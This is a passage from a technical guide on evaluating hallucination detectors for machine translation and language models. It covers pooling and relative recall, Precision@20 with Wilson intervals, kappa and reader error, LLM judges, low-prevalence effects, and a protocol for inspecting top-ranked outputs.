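Search researchers call this way of collecting labels pooling. At TREC, for example, assessors read only documents that at least one competing system had ranked highly. Pooling makes it practical to evaluate detectors on a very large collection, but an evaluator can then measure recall only relative to what some method flagged. Suppose the pool holds 294 hallucinations and one detector flagged 200 of them, a relative recall of 68%. If the collection contains another 300 hallucinations that no method flagged, the detector's true recall is 200 out of 594, or 34%, but the evaluator would not know this because nobody read those 300 translations.

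Relative recall still lets us compare the methods that contributed to the pool. It is less fair to later detectors, which may find unlabeled hallucinations outside the pool.

The 294 hallucinations in the pool are 0.023% of the 1.3 million translations. The true prevalence is almost certainly higher, because the translators read only a small part of each method's worst 0.4%.

This sampling also makes precision harder to interpret. The 250 translations a method ranks worst account for half of its labels but only 5% of the 5,000 it flagged. If 30% of those 250 and 2% of the sample from the rest were hallucinations, the plain average would be 16%, but weighting each group by its true size would give a precision of 3.4% for all 5,000.

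### When an old threshold finds almost nothing

Earlier studies of translation in unfamiliar subject areas treated a translation as a hallucination if its chrF2 score was below 1%. This score measures how many short character sequences the translation shares with a reference translation. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied the 1% cutoff to all 1.3 million translations, it flagged two.

This failure came more from the cutoff than from the score. With the threshold set to flag the worst-scoring 0.4% of translations instead, chrF2 was among the methods that easily detected fully detached hallucinations. A fixed alarm rate avoids this kind of failure, but it would produce 5,000 alarms even for a flawless set of 1.3 million translations.

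Guerreiro and colleagues computed their thresholds from the whole collection but got very similar results with only 10,000 translations. In a sample of that size, a threshold set to flag 0.4% of translations flags 40, and its true alarm rate would usually be between 0.29% and 0.53%.

Among methods that need no reference translation, the average log-probability worked best. It did about as well as COMET, a trained quality measure that does use a reference. Most of the translations flagged by COMET-QE, the version without a reference, were faulty, but few were hallucinations. Keeping only the translations flagged by both COMET-QE and log-probability would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations found by log-probability. Requiring two detectors to agree is therefore useful only if both can detect the kind of error the evaluator is looking for.

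They also tested an automatic response to alarms. For 200 translations with low log-probability, they generated ten alternatives each and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, so a false alarm used extra computing time but did little harm to the text.

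### Three detectors and an enriched test

Xu and colleagues ran a conventional enriched test and also inspected a small amount of ordinary output. They looked only for detached hallucinations, which they defined as translations with large segments unrelated to the source.

For the enriched test, they gave their translation models material unlike the news and other text used in training. One model translated TED talks from English into Chinese, and the other translated European Union legislation from German into English. For each language pair, they selected about 200 translations that shared few words with the reference, 50 with low COMET scores, 50 with low LASER similarity, and 50 at random. Bilingual annotators found hallucinations in 111 of 408 Chinese translations (27%) and 189 of 423 English ones (45%). LASER was also one of the detectors under test, and the translations selected for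 low LASER similarity include any that it had misjudged.

The three best detectors use different information:

- **LASER** turns a sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. The hallucination score is the distance between the lists for the source and the translation.
- **XLM-R** is a multilingual language model that Xu and colleagues trained further on about 300,000 examples. They made hallucinations for it by, for instance, pairing a source sentence with a random translation.
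- **The LRP detector** uses layerwise relevance propagation, a technique that works backward through the translation model. For each token of the translation, it divides the credit among the source tokens and the tokens already translated, in shares that add up to 1.

In a normal translation, the source tokens with the largest shares change as the translation proceeds. In a hallucination, the shares hardly change from one token to the next, and a few source tokens dominate, especially near the beginning of the sentence. The LRP detector, a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters, measures these patterns. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 translations and provoked the hallucinations among them by misspelling words, changing capitalization or inserting an extra token. When they removed the measure of how constant the shares are, the detector's AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.17.

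### Twenty translations per detector

The more realistic test used the 10,000 English–Chinese news translations discussed earlier under alarm rates. Xu and colleagues drew the sentences at random from articles published in 2021, and they expected few hallucinations because the model had been trained on news. They ranked the translations with each detector and checked the top 20 in each ranking by hand. The table shows the results next to those from the enriched test, with Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

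| Detector | AUROC, German–English | AUROC, English–Chinese | Precision@20 on ordinary news | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 | 35% (7 of 20) | 18% to 57% |
| XLM-R | 0.456 | 0.933 | 45% (9 of 20) | 26% to 66% |
| LRP | 0.914 | 0.965 | 45% (9 of 20) | 26% to 66% |
| Random | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0% (0 of 20) | 0% to 16% |

Nine hallucinations in 20 translations are strong evidence that a detector works. The random list's score provides very little information about prevalence, because if 0.2% of translations are hallucinations, 96% of random lists of 20 contain none.

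The test can't separate the three detectors. An evaluator would need about 375 labels per detector for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 35% and 45%, which means reading each detector's top 20 from about 19 pools of 10,000 translations.

The enriched test had shown a much clearer gap between LASER and the other two on English–Chinese. In that test's German–English column, however, XLM-R ranked legal translations slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the further training had used news. The inspection covered only English–Chinese news, which was similar to that training data, so XLM-R's 45% would probably not carry over to legal texts.

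### Pairs of detectors at a 1% alarm rate

Precision was much higher when two detectors, each set to flag 1% of these translations, had to flag the same one. Xu and colleagues write that LRP with LASER detected 9 hallucinations with 89% precision, and LRP with XLM-R detected 12 with 83%.

These numbers make sense only if 9 and 12 count all the flagged translations, correct or not. Eight correct flags out of 9 give a precision of 88.9%, and 10 out of 12 give 83.3%. If 9 counted only the true hallucinations, a precision of 89% would require 10.1 flagged translations. The pairs therefore flagged 0.09% and 0.12% of the translations, while each detector alone flagged 1%.

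Two unrelated lists of 100 translations out of 10,000 would share one on average. The two pairs of lists here shared 9 and 12 translations, of which one and two, respectively, were false alarms. If about 90 of the 100 flags on each list were false and the detectors made their mistakes independently, each pair would share 0.8 false alarms on average. The observed counts are consistent with independent mistakes but far too small to establish that the mistakes were independent.

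The Wilson intervals are wide (57% to 98% for 8 of 9, and 55% to 95% for 10 of 12) and overlap slightly with the interval for 9 of 20. If the labels were independent and a pair were no more precise than the LRP detector alone, a gap this large in the pair's favor would occur about 3% or 4% of the time. The advantage is probably real, although the labels are not fully independent because the same translations can appear on both lists.

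It's harder to say how much of that advantage comes from agreement. Part of it probably comes from raising fewer alarms, since Xu and colleagues judged the pairs on 9 and 12 translations and the single detectors on 20. They don't report how the hallucinations ranked within the top 20. If the LRP detector had ranked its nine hallucinations first, its precision over nine translations would have been 100%. They also give no precision for the roughly 100 translations that each detector flagged alone. The clearest comparison is how much people had to read to find hallucinations. They found 10 in 12 translations with the pair of LRP and XLM-R, and 9 in 20 with each detector alone.

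Recall is unknown for all of these lists, because nobody read the other translations. The ten confirmed hallucinations show only that at least 0.1% of the translations in this sample were hallucinations. That pair found half of the hallucinations if there were 20 in total, or a tenth if there were 100.

### Projecting the enriched result

On the enriched English–Chinese set, the LRP detector had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 85.6% at its default threshold, which implies a false-positive rate of 4.6%. If 0.2% of translations were hallucinations, it would find about 17 of the 20 hallucinations in 10,000 translations and wrongly flag about 456 correct translations, so its precision would be 3.6%.

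This projection is consistent with the 45% found among the top 20. The default threshold would produce more than 470 alarms, with hallucinations concentrated near the top of the list. If the scores follow two bell curves that match the enriched recall and false-positive rate, about 39% of the top 20 would be hallucinations on average, well within the interval for the measured result.

The true precision at the default threshold may nevertheless be higher than 3.6%, because the enriched set contained many difficult cases. Of its 297 translations that were not detached hallucinations, only 154 were faithful, while 80 left out part of the source, 58 contained a few unfaithful phrases, and five were incomprehensible. Xu and colleagues found that the LRP detector was most likely to wrongly flag incomprehensible translations, followed by incomplete ones. A model that translates familiar news should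 produce fewer of both. If the false-positive rate on news were 1% and recall stayed the same, precision would be about 15%.

Recall could also be higher or lower on news. The detector can miss hallucinations that arise because the source contains a long stretch of rare words, and how often these occur depends on the material. A count of the news translations that scored above the default threshold would have put an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which can't exceed the alarm rate for a working detector. Xu and colleagues described their inspection as a small stress test and called for a more systematic evaluation.

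### Languages with less training data

Hallucinations are much more common in some languages than in German or Chinese. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 100 translation directions, such as English to Yoruba, with the M2M-100 family of models. Hallucination rates were well above 10% in some directions with little training data, mostly in translations out of English. The study also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Its hallucinations were different, consisting mainly of text in the wrong language, unrequested additions and failed attempts to translate. A detector that works on one model's hallucinations may therefore do worse on another's.

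*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is a labeled benchmark for 18 translation directions, including those between English and each of Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. All translations came from one version of NLLB-200, a multilingual model from Meta. Each direction has between 144 and 197 labeled translations. Dale and colleagues drew some uniformly at random, sampled others with a preference for those that detectors had scored as suspicious, and took the rest from the translations with the very worst scores.

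In every direction, at least 3% of the labeled translations contained a hallucination. This rate comes from an enriched sample and a broader definition than Xu and colleagues used, since one or two unsupported words were enough. The dataset records how each translation was selected, so a user could estimate the ordinary rate from the randomly selected translations alone, but there are only 39 to 51 of these per direction. Even if none of 40 translations contained a hallucination, the Wilson interval for prevalence would extend to 9%.

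The benchmark is more informative about detectors. Dale and colleagues measured how often a detector ranks a more severe case above a less severe one, which equals the AUROC when there are only two categories. The best average score for hallucinations was 0.89 in translation directions with plenty of training data and 0.79 in those with little. XNLI, which uses a separate language model to check whether the source and translation imply each other, scored well in the first group but close to chance in the second.

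They also checked whether provoked hallucinations are a good substitute for natural ones. They provoked hallucinations by multiplying by 0.3 the signals that carry the source text into the translation. Human annotators labeled the results the same way as the natural translations.

| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Provoked hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
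| ALTI (contribution of the source to the translation) | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The ranking of the two detectors reversed. ALTI probably did better because it measures the influence of the source, which the intervention had weakened.

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) had no labeled natural hallucinations for Sinhala-to-English translation. They trained a detector on artificially altered translations, and it had 94.9% precision and 97.7% recall on a test set with 50% hallucinations. They then applied it to translations of 1,485 ordinary sentences by each of eight systems. The number of flagged translations ranged from 51 for the smaller of two NLLB models to 433 for OPUS-MT.

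Nobody labeled these translations, so the precision of the alarms is unknown. The synthetic results imply a false-positive rate of about 5%, which would give roughly 79 false alarms in 1,485 faithful translations. The two NLLB models triggered only 51 and 70 alarms, so false alarms alone could explain their counts. The 433 alarms for OPUS-MT are harder to explain this way, but that model may produce more awkward or loosely worded translations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that thresholds tuned on balanced synthetic data flag too much real output, and they present the counts as a sign of relative risk.

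They also used the log-probability as a warning signal, setting the threshold at each system's own 30th percentile. This flagged 446 translations for every system, however good the system was. Such a threshold can help someone choose which translations to read, but it can't show which system hallucinates more.

### Half a million sentences and a language-model translator

A much larger search used ALMA-7B-R, a translator built from the Llama 2 language model. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, sampled 500,000 English news sentences for their test and translated them into five languages. Their detector, BLASER 2.0-QE, rates the similarity in meaning between source and translation from 1 to 5, and they converted the rating into a hallucination score:

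hallucination score = 1 − rating / 5

The detector used the same threshold, a score of 0.5, for every language instead of a fixed alarm rate. The share of translations it flagged ranged from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. Native speakers checked the flagged translations in a separate development set of the same size and confirmed serious errors in 87% of the German ones and 97% of the Chinese ones.

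The German figure is consistent with 41 of the 47 flagged translations being hallucinations, with a Wilson interval of 75% to 94%. That precision is still high for such a rare error. Six false alarms in roughly half a million sentences is about one for every 80,000 correct translations. Tang and colleagues used a very strict threshold, and they didn't measure how many hallucinations scored below it.

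The reported hallucination rate is the share of translations that the detector flags, so it depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows the number of flagged translations in the test set.

| Target language | Score of at least 0.5 | At least 0.45 | At least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 59 | 199 |
| Czech | 179 | 380 | 1,388 |
| Russian | 196 | 297 | 765 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 1,271 | 4,873 |
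| Chinese | 2,192 | 6,024 | 17,994 |
| Average share flagged | 0.13% | 0.34% | 1.07% |
| Average share after further training | 0.005% | 0.044% | 0.27% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies the average rate by more than eight. Some of the additional alarms are surely real hallucinations, but Tang and colleagues warn that hallucinations are harder to distinguish at lower scores. Using the same threshold for every language reveals large differences between languages, provided that a given score means the same thing in each one. The native speakers checked this for only two of the five languages.

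The last row shows the effect of further training the translator to prefer good translations over its own hallucinated ones. Alarms fell by 96% at the strictest threshold but by only 75% at the loosest. The same detector had selected the training examples, so the translator may partly have learned to avoid its high scores. Tang and colleagues confirmed the improvement with a separate method that detects repeated phrases.

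That method would have suited ALMA better than it suited the older translator. Between 58% and 86% of ALMA's flagged translations were oscillatory, depending on the language, compared with 29% of the hallucinations in the 2022 pool. The two samples came from different detectors, which may explain part of the difference.

### What newer models leave to find

Standard test sets now yield too few hallucinations to be useful for evaluating detectors. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that leading language models have a hallucination rate of 0% on established translation datasets but hallucinate significantly on HalloMTBench, a new benchmark designed to expose their failures. As with the random list in Xu and colleagues' test, finding no hallucinations doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If none of 1,000 translations is a hallucination, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. The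 HalloMTBench results show that the models can fail, but not how often they do so on ordinary text.

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, about 8,000 to 10,000 per pair, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 9,000 translations would contain only about 18 hallucinations, so even a dataset this large would need enrichment, or weaker translation models, to provide many examples for every pair.

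The inspection method also needs a larger pool when hallucinations are rarer. If the 0.005% that Tang and colleagues measured after further training were the true prevalence, a pool of 10,000 translations would contain no hallucinations about 60% of the time, and every detector's Precision@20 would then be zero. To expect 20 hallucinations in the pool, as in the running example, an evaluator would have to translate and score 400,000 sentences, though people would still need to read only the top 20.

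## How far the people who inspect flagged outputs can be trusted

The intervals given so far for Precision@20 assume that readers labeled all 20 outputs correctly. But readers overlook some hallucinations and mark some correct outputs as hallucinated. Few studies measure how often this happens, because doing so requires labels more reliable than the readers' own. Most instead report how often readers agree with each other.

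### How often readers agree

Two people who label outputs without looking at them will still agree on many, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of outputs that two readers label the same way. Chance agreement is the share they would label the same way if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers, and Fleiss's kappa extends this to three or more.

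Xu and colleagues had three bilingual annotators label the translations in their enriched test sets. The annotators chose among five labels, such as "incomplete translation", which Xu and colleagues then reduced to detached hallucination or not. Fleiss's kappa was 0.77 for German–English and 0.64 for English–Chinese. Given the share of hallucinations in each set, these values imply that two annotators agreed on about 89% and 86% of the translations, respectively. A majority vote settled disputes in the German–English set, and a bilingual speaker settled those in the English–Chinese set.

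These figures don't cover the top-20 lists of news translations. Xu and colleagues report that they examined those translations manually, but not how many people read them, whether the readers agreed, or whether the readers knew which detector had chosen a translation. LASER had seven hits and the other two detectors had nine each, so two borderline decisions could have created or hidden a difference.

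Agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they have to recognize. Guerreiro and colleagues used a test to choose two professional translators, gave them three hours of tutorials, and had both label the same 400 translations. Li and Liu had two annotators look for invented figures in machine-written financial summaries (*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, 2026).

| Study | What readers had to recognize | Kappa |
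|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Translation fully detached from the source | 0.89 |
| | Oscillatory hallucination | 0.86 |
| | Translation that omits part of the source | 0.73 |
| | Translation strongly but not fully detached | 0.45 |
| Li and Liu | Invented amount with a currency ("USD 1.3 billion") | 0.88 |
| | Invented amount without one ("3.3 billion") | 0.66 |
| | Unsupported claim that implies a figure ("stable debt levels") | 0.45 |

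In both studies, readers agreed on blatant cases and often disagreed on subtle or partial ones. Xu and colleagues counted any translation with large segments unrelated to the source as a hallucination, so their definition includes the strongly detached cases that Guerreiro and colleagues' translators found hard to agree on.

### Kappa when almost every output is correct

Kappa can be zero or negative even when raters agree on most items. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. This happens if one rater gives all 14 models the same score and the other gives that score to 13. Chance agreement is then 14/14 × 13/14, which equals the observed agreement, so the numerator of kappa is zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal issues, kappa for one quality was −0.11 although 78.6% of the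 ratings matched exactly.

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), five social science students reviewed answers from an Icelandic service about the European Union. At least two students read each of 82 answers. They agreed on whether an answer was free of hallucinations 74% of the time, yet Fleiss's kappa was negative, meaning they agreed less often than expected by chance.

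Researchers call this the kappa paradox. If nearly all outputs are correct, two readers who mostly answer "correct" will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, so a few disagreements can bring it close to zero. The Icelandic study therefore prefers Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates.

The following table compares the two statistics for two independent readers, each of whom recognizes 90% of hallucinations and wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as hallucinations.

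| True prevalence | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one reader's hallucination labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 91% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 99% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 48% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.98 | 15% |

The readers are equally skilled in every row, so comparing kappas from test sets with very different shares of hallucinations is unfair. About half of the gap between Xu and colleagues' two kappas comes from the lower share of hallucinations in the English–Chinese set.

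But a low kappa is also a useful warning. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 85% of a reader's hallucination labels are wrong, which an AC1 of 0.98 completely hides. Suppose both readers mark the same share q of outputs as hallucinated. Then

chance that the second reader confirms a hallucination label from the first = q + κ × (1 − q)

When q is small, this is almost the same as kappa. For strongly detached translations, which made up less than 3% of Guerreiro and colleagues' collection, a kappa of 0.45 means that the second translator would confirm slightly fewer than half of the first one's labels. The negative kappa in the Icelandic study means that a student was no more likely to mark an answer as hallucinated when a colleague had done so. That result is uncertain because it rests on only 82 shared answers, but the paradox doesn't make those labels any more reliable. It helps to publish how many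 outputs both readers marked, how many only one marked, and how many neither marked.

### How often readers are right

Two readers can agree on a label and both be wrong. Chen and colleagues measured annotators' accuracy when they prepared TRIVIA+. They trained 18 annotators in two rounds to label single sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time.

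Adding a second annotator helps less than it would if annotators made their mistakes independently. With only two possible labels, two independent annotators who were each 77% accurate would be right about 92% of the time when they agreed. With four labels the figure should be higher, because two mistaken annotators would often pick different wrong labels. Some sentences apparently mislead most annotators, and a second opinion doesn't help with those.

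Chen and colleagues suspect that the long articles made the task especially hard. A reader comparing one news sentence with its translation has much less to check and may well do better than 77%, but nobody has measured this for the top-20 lists.

Longer outputs also give readers more chances to raise a false alarm. TRIVIA+ treats an answer as hallucinated if any sentence in it is. If a reader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking each correct sentence, they would wrongly mark nearly 10% of correct ten-sentence answers. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by taking a majority vote on each sentence before combining the sentence labels into one label for the answer. After the first round of labeling, they dropped several annotators whom a statistical model had identified as unreliable, and had three people label everything else.

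### Language models as judges

A language model could be used instead of human readers, since it can label all 10,000 outputs in a pool. Chen and colleagues had a large commercial model judge the answers in TRIVIA+, and 74.9% of its labels were correct. This is close to the 77% for a single annotator, although the annotators labeled sentences and the model labeled whole answers.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how well such a judge would perform when errors are rare. In the same study's comparison of detectors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge caught 82% of the hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+, and its precision of 60% implies that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful ones. If only 0.2% of outputs were hallucinations, a judge with those rates would flag 29% of a random sample. Newer models do better, but Claude Opus 4.7 still wrongly flagged 15% of the correct references in *HALLMARK*.

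Language models may also tend to find whatever they are asked to look for. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a GPT model and two human raters labeled the emotions in 100 posts. In 24 of 27 disagreements, the model reported an emotion that the human rater did not. The study did not examine hallucinations, but its result fits Claude's high false-positive rate on TRIVIA+.

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the detector it tests. Chen and colleagues scored several detectors against both the commercial model's labels and the final human labels.

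| Detector | F1 against the model's labels | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt with three examples added | 92.9% | 69.2% |
| Judge prompt rewritten by an optimization tool | 91.2% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 70.8% | 66.3% |

The detectors in the first two rows are variations on the judge, and they gained by far the most. Labeling mistakes that a detector doesn't share lower its score instead. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the F1 of the detector in the first row fell to 61.3%. An evaluator who uses a language model to label a top-20 list should therefore choose one that none of the detectors relies on, and have people check at least a sample of its labels.

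### What rarity does to judgment

Readers may also become less accurate when hallucinations are rare. The best evidence comes from experiments on visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task of this kind, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did.

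People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-scanning game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experience doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, which also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false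 alarms.

Haste may partly explain why people miss rare targets, since people in one experiment caught many of their own misses when allowed to correct their last response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches at target prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

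Rarity can also change what people count as an example of a category. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who kept seeing the original mixture did not change their judgments.

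The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, instructed them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

In one of the seven studies, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 written research proposals. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

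In the search experiments, people missed clear targets, which lowered their recall. But in Levari and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more borderline cases, which would raise a reader's false-positive rate. The same person might make both errors. After reading hundreds of correct translations, they might overlook an invented date in one translation and mark another as a hallucination when it is only loose.

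None of these experiments involved hallucinations, so we can only guess how far they apply. The ethics study is the closest, because its participants read text and applied a category with unclear boundaries, much as readers do when they judge partly detached translations. Visual search is more like looking through a long article for support for a claim than like checking a one-sentence translation, which a careful reader can compare with the source word by word. But lapses of attention seem likely in any repetitive task.

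If the effects apply, they should matter less for a top-20 list than for a random sample, because nearly half of the outputs on a good list are hallucinations. But when inspectors read the list from the highest score down, hallucinations become rarer as they go, which resembles Levari and colleagues' experiment. They might then judge the same borderline output correct at rank 3 and a hallucination at rank 18.

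### Why labels at the top of a ranking are more robust

Even if a reader's skill never changed, labels would distort a low prevalence far more than a high one. The share of outputs that a reader marks as hallucinated follows the same formula as a detector's alarm rate:

observed rate = prevalence × reader's recall + (1 − prevalence) × reader's false-positive rate

Prevalence here means the true share of hallucinations among the outputs the person reads. For a top-20 list, this is the list's true precision. The table shows the formula's results for two hypothetical readers and for a judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates on TRIVIA+.

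| Recall and false-positive rate | Observed if the truth is 45% | If the truth is 10% | If the truth is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 46% | 18% | 10.2% |
| 90% and 1% | 41% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| 82% and 29% | 53% | 34% | 29% |

A fairly careless reader, with a 10% false-positive rate, measures a true hallucination rate of 45% as 46%. A much more careful reader, with a 1% false-positive rate, measures a true rate of 0.2% as 1.2%, six times too high, because there are far more correct outputs to mislabel. In a list of 20 with 11 correct outputs, the careless reader wrongly marks about one of them as a hallucination. In a random sample of 1,000, the careful reader usually finds the two hallucinations but also wrongly marks about ten correct outputs.

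The close match between 45% and 46% is partly luck, because this reader's missed hallucinations and false alarms nearly cancel out. They would cancel exactly if 50% of the outputs were hallucinated, but a true rate of 90% would appear as 82%. Individual labels are less reliable than the total, and about 12% of the outputs marked as hallucinated on the 45% list would be correct.

Correct outputs near the top may also be unusually hard to judge. A detector often ranks a translation highly because it is garbled or incomplete, and readers are likely to disagree about these cases. If the careless reader wrongly marked 25% of such correct outputs as hallucinations, a true precision of 45% would be measured as 54%.

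Reader error also shrinks the observed differences between detectors. If two lists are equally hard to read, the observed difference in precision is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the reader's recall minus their false-positive rate. For the careless reader, that factor is 0.8, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.

### Correcting for reader error

An evaluator who knows a reader's recall and false-positive rate can solve the formula for the true share. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

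corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the careless reader, the correction turns an observed 46% into (46 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 45%, which is the true value. It also widens the interval. If this reader marks 9 of 20 outputs, the correction changes the estimate from 45% to 44% and the interval from 26–66% to about 20–70%, even if the reader's error rates are known exactly.

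At low prevalence, the correction requires knowing the reader's error rates more precisely than anyone is likely to. Suppose the careful reader marks 1.18% of a very large random sample. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected rate is 0.2%. If the false-positive rate were 0.8%, the corrected rate would be 0.43%, and at 1.2% it would be just below zero. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 outputs known to be correct.

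The correction also fails if the error rates come from different material. Li and Liu used a pattern-matching program to count invented currency amounts, then compared some of its labels with those of the two annotators. The program had a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 13.0%. It had flagged 5.4% for the untuned language model, and correcting that figure with these error rates gives −9%.

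The program's false-positive rate varied with the source text. Six of its seven false alarms came from the untuned model's summaries of real company filings that contained figures. Most of the 240 test texts were synthetic, and on those the program flagged none of this model's summaries. Li and Liu also left out cases the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest, so the published error rates may be too favorable. An evaluator who estimates a reader's error rates only from undisputed outputs will make the same mistake.

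The correction is useless for a reader whose recall is close to their false-positive rate, because the denominator is then nearly zero and small changes in the observed rate produce very large changes in the result.

For most top-20 lists, improving the labels is better than correcting them afterwards. The correction is still useful for checking how much plausible reader errors could change the result.

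### A protocol for inspecting the top k

The following steps reduce the errors described above. Some rest on measurements, others only on reasoning.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix k and write down the definition, with borderline examples, before anyone sees the rankings | Nobody can then choose the k or the definition that favors one detector | Evidence that agreement falls for partial and subtle cases; reasoning for fixing k |
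| Merge the top-k lists of all detectors and remove duplicates | An output gets the same label for every detector that ranked it highly, and people read it only once | Reasoning |
| Add randomly drawn outputs and shuffle everything | Readers can't assume that an output is suspicious, and the random outputs show how they treat ordinary text | Levari and colleagues' experiments support shuffling, by analogy; reasoning for the rest |
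| Hide scores and detector names | Readers can't favor a detector or defer to a high score | Reasoning |
| Have two people read independently and a third settle disputes | Many mistakes by one reader come to light | Evidence from TRIVIA+ (77% accuracy for one annotator, 89% when two agreed) |
| Allow "cannot tell" | A forced guess would hide real doubt | Reasoning |
| Publish the outputs with every reader's labels | Others can find mistakes or apply another definition | Experience with *HALLMARK*, where a later check found real papers among the supposedly invented references |

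The case for hiding detector names from reviewers is plausible but untested here. In the Icelandic study, reviewers could see whether an answer relied on curated articles or web pages. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* acknowledges that this may have influenced them but does not measure the effect.

Independent reading matters because a reader who sees a colleague's label may simply accept it. In the visual search experiments, having two people work together did not reduce misses. Those experiments don't show whether two separate readings would, but the accuracy figures from TRIVIA+ suggest they would.

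Suppose an evaluator compares detectors A, B and C with k = 20. The three lists have 60 places but contain only 48 different outputs, because three outputs appear on all three lists and six appear on two. The evaluator adds 52 outputs drawn at random from the rest of the pool, for a total of 100.

At two judgments a minute, each of the two main readers needs 50 minutes. If each labels 90% of outputs correctly and they make mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 18 outputs, which will take the third reader another nine minutes. The final labels would then be about 97% accurate. Real readers share some of their mistakes, as the TRIVIA+ annotators apparently did, so the actual accuracy would be lower.

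The results might look like this:

| Detector | Hallucinations | Correct | Cannot tell | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 | 45% to 50% |
| B | 9 | 9 | 2 | 45% to 55% |
| C | 6 | 13 | 1 | 30% to 35% |

The lower figure for each detector counts the undecided outputs as correct, and the higher figure counts them as hallucinations. These ranges reflect only the readers' doubts. The statistical uncertainty from having just 20 outputs is much larger.

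To compare A with C, the evaluator can ignore the hallucinations that both detectors ranked in their top 20. Suppose there are four. A's list then has five hallucinations that are not in C's, and C's has two that are not in A's. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time, so the inspection does not show that A is better.

The random outputs are a check on the readers. Suppose the final labels include one hallucination among the 52. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the sample has only about a 10% chance of containing a real one, whereas labels that are 97% accurate would include one or two false positives on average. The evaluator should look at that output again before treating it as a hallucination that all three detectors missed. If the readers had marked ten of the 52, the definition of a hallucination would probably be too loose, or the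 readers too quick to find fault, and their labels for the top 20 would be doubtful as well.

The number of random outputs is a compromise. The merged lists contain 14 different hallucinations, so with 52 random outputs added, about 14% of what people read is hallucinated. Adding 500 would measure the readers' false-positive rate much more precisely but reduce that share to under 3%. If the visual search results apply to reading, people would then miss more of the hallucinations that the inspection is meant to count.

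## Estimating the errors a detector misses

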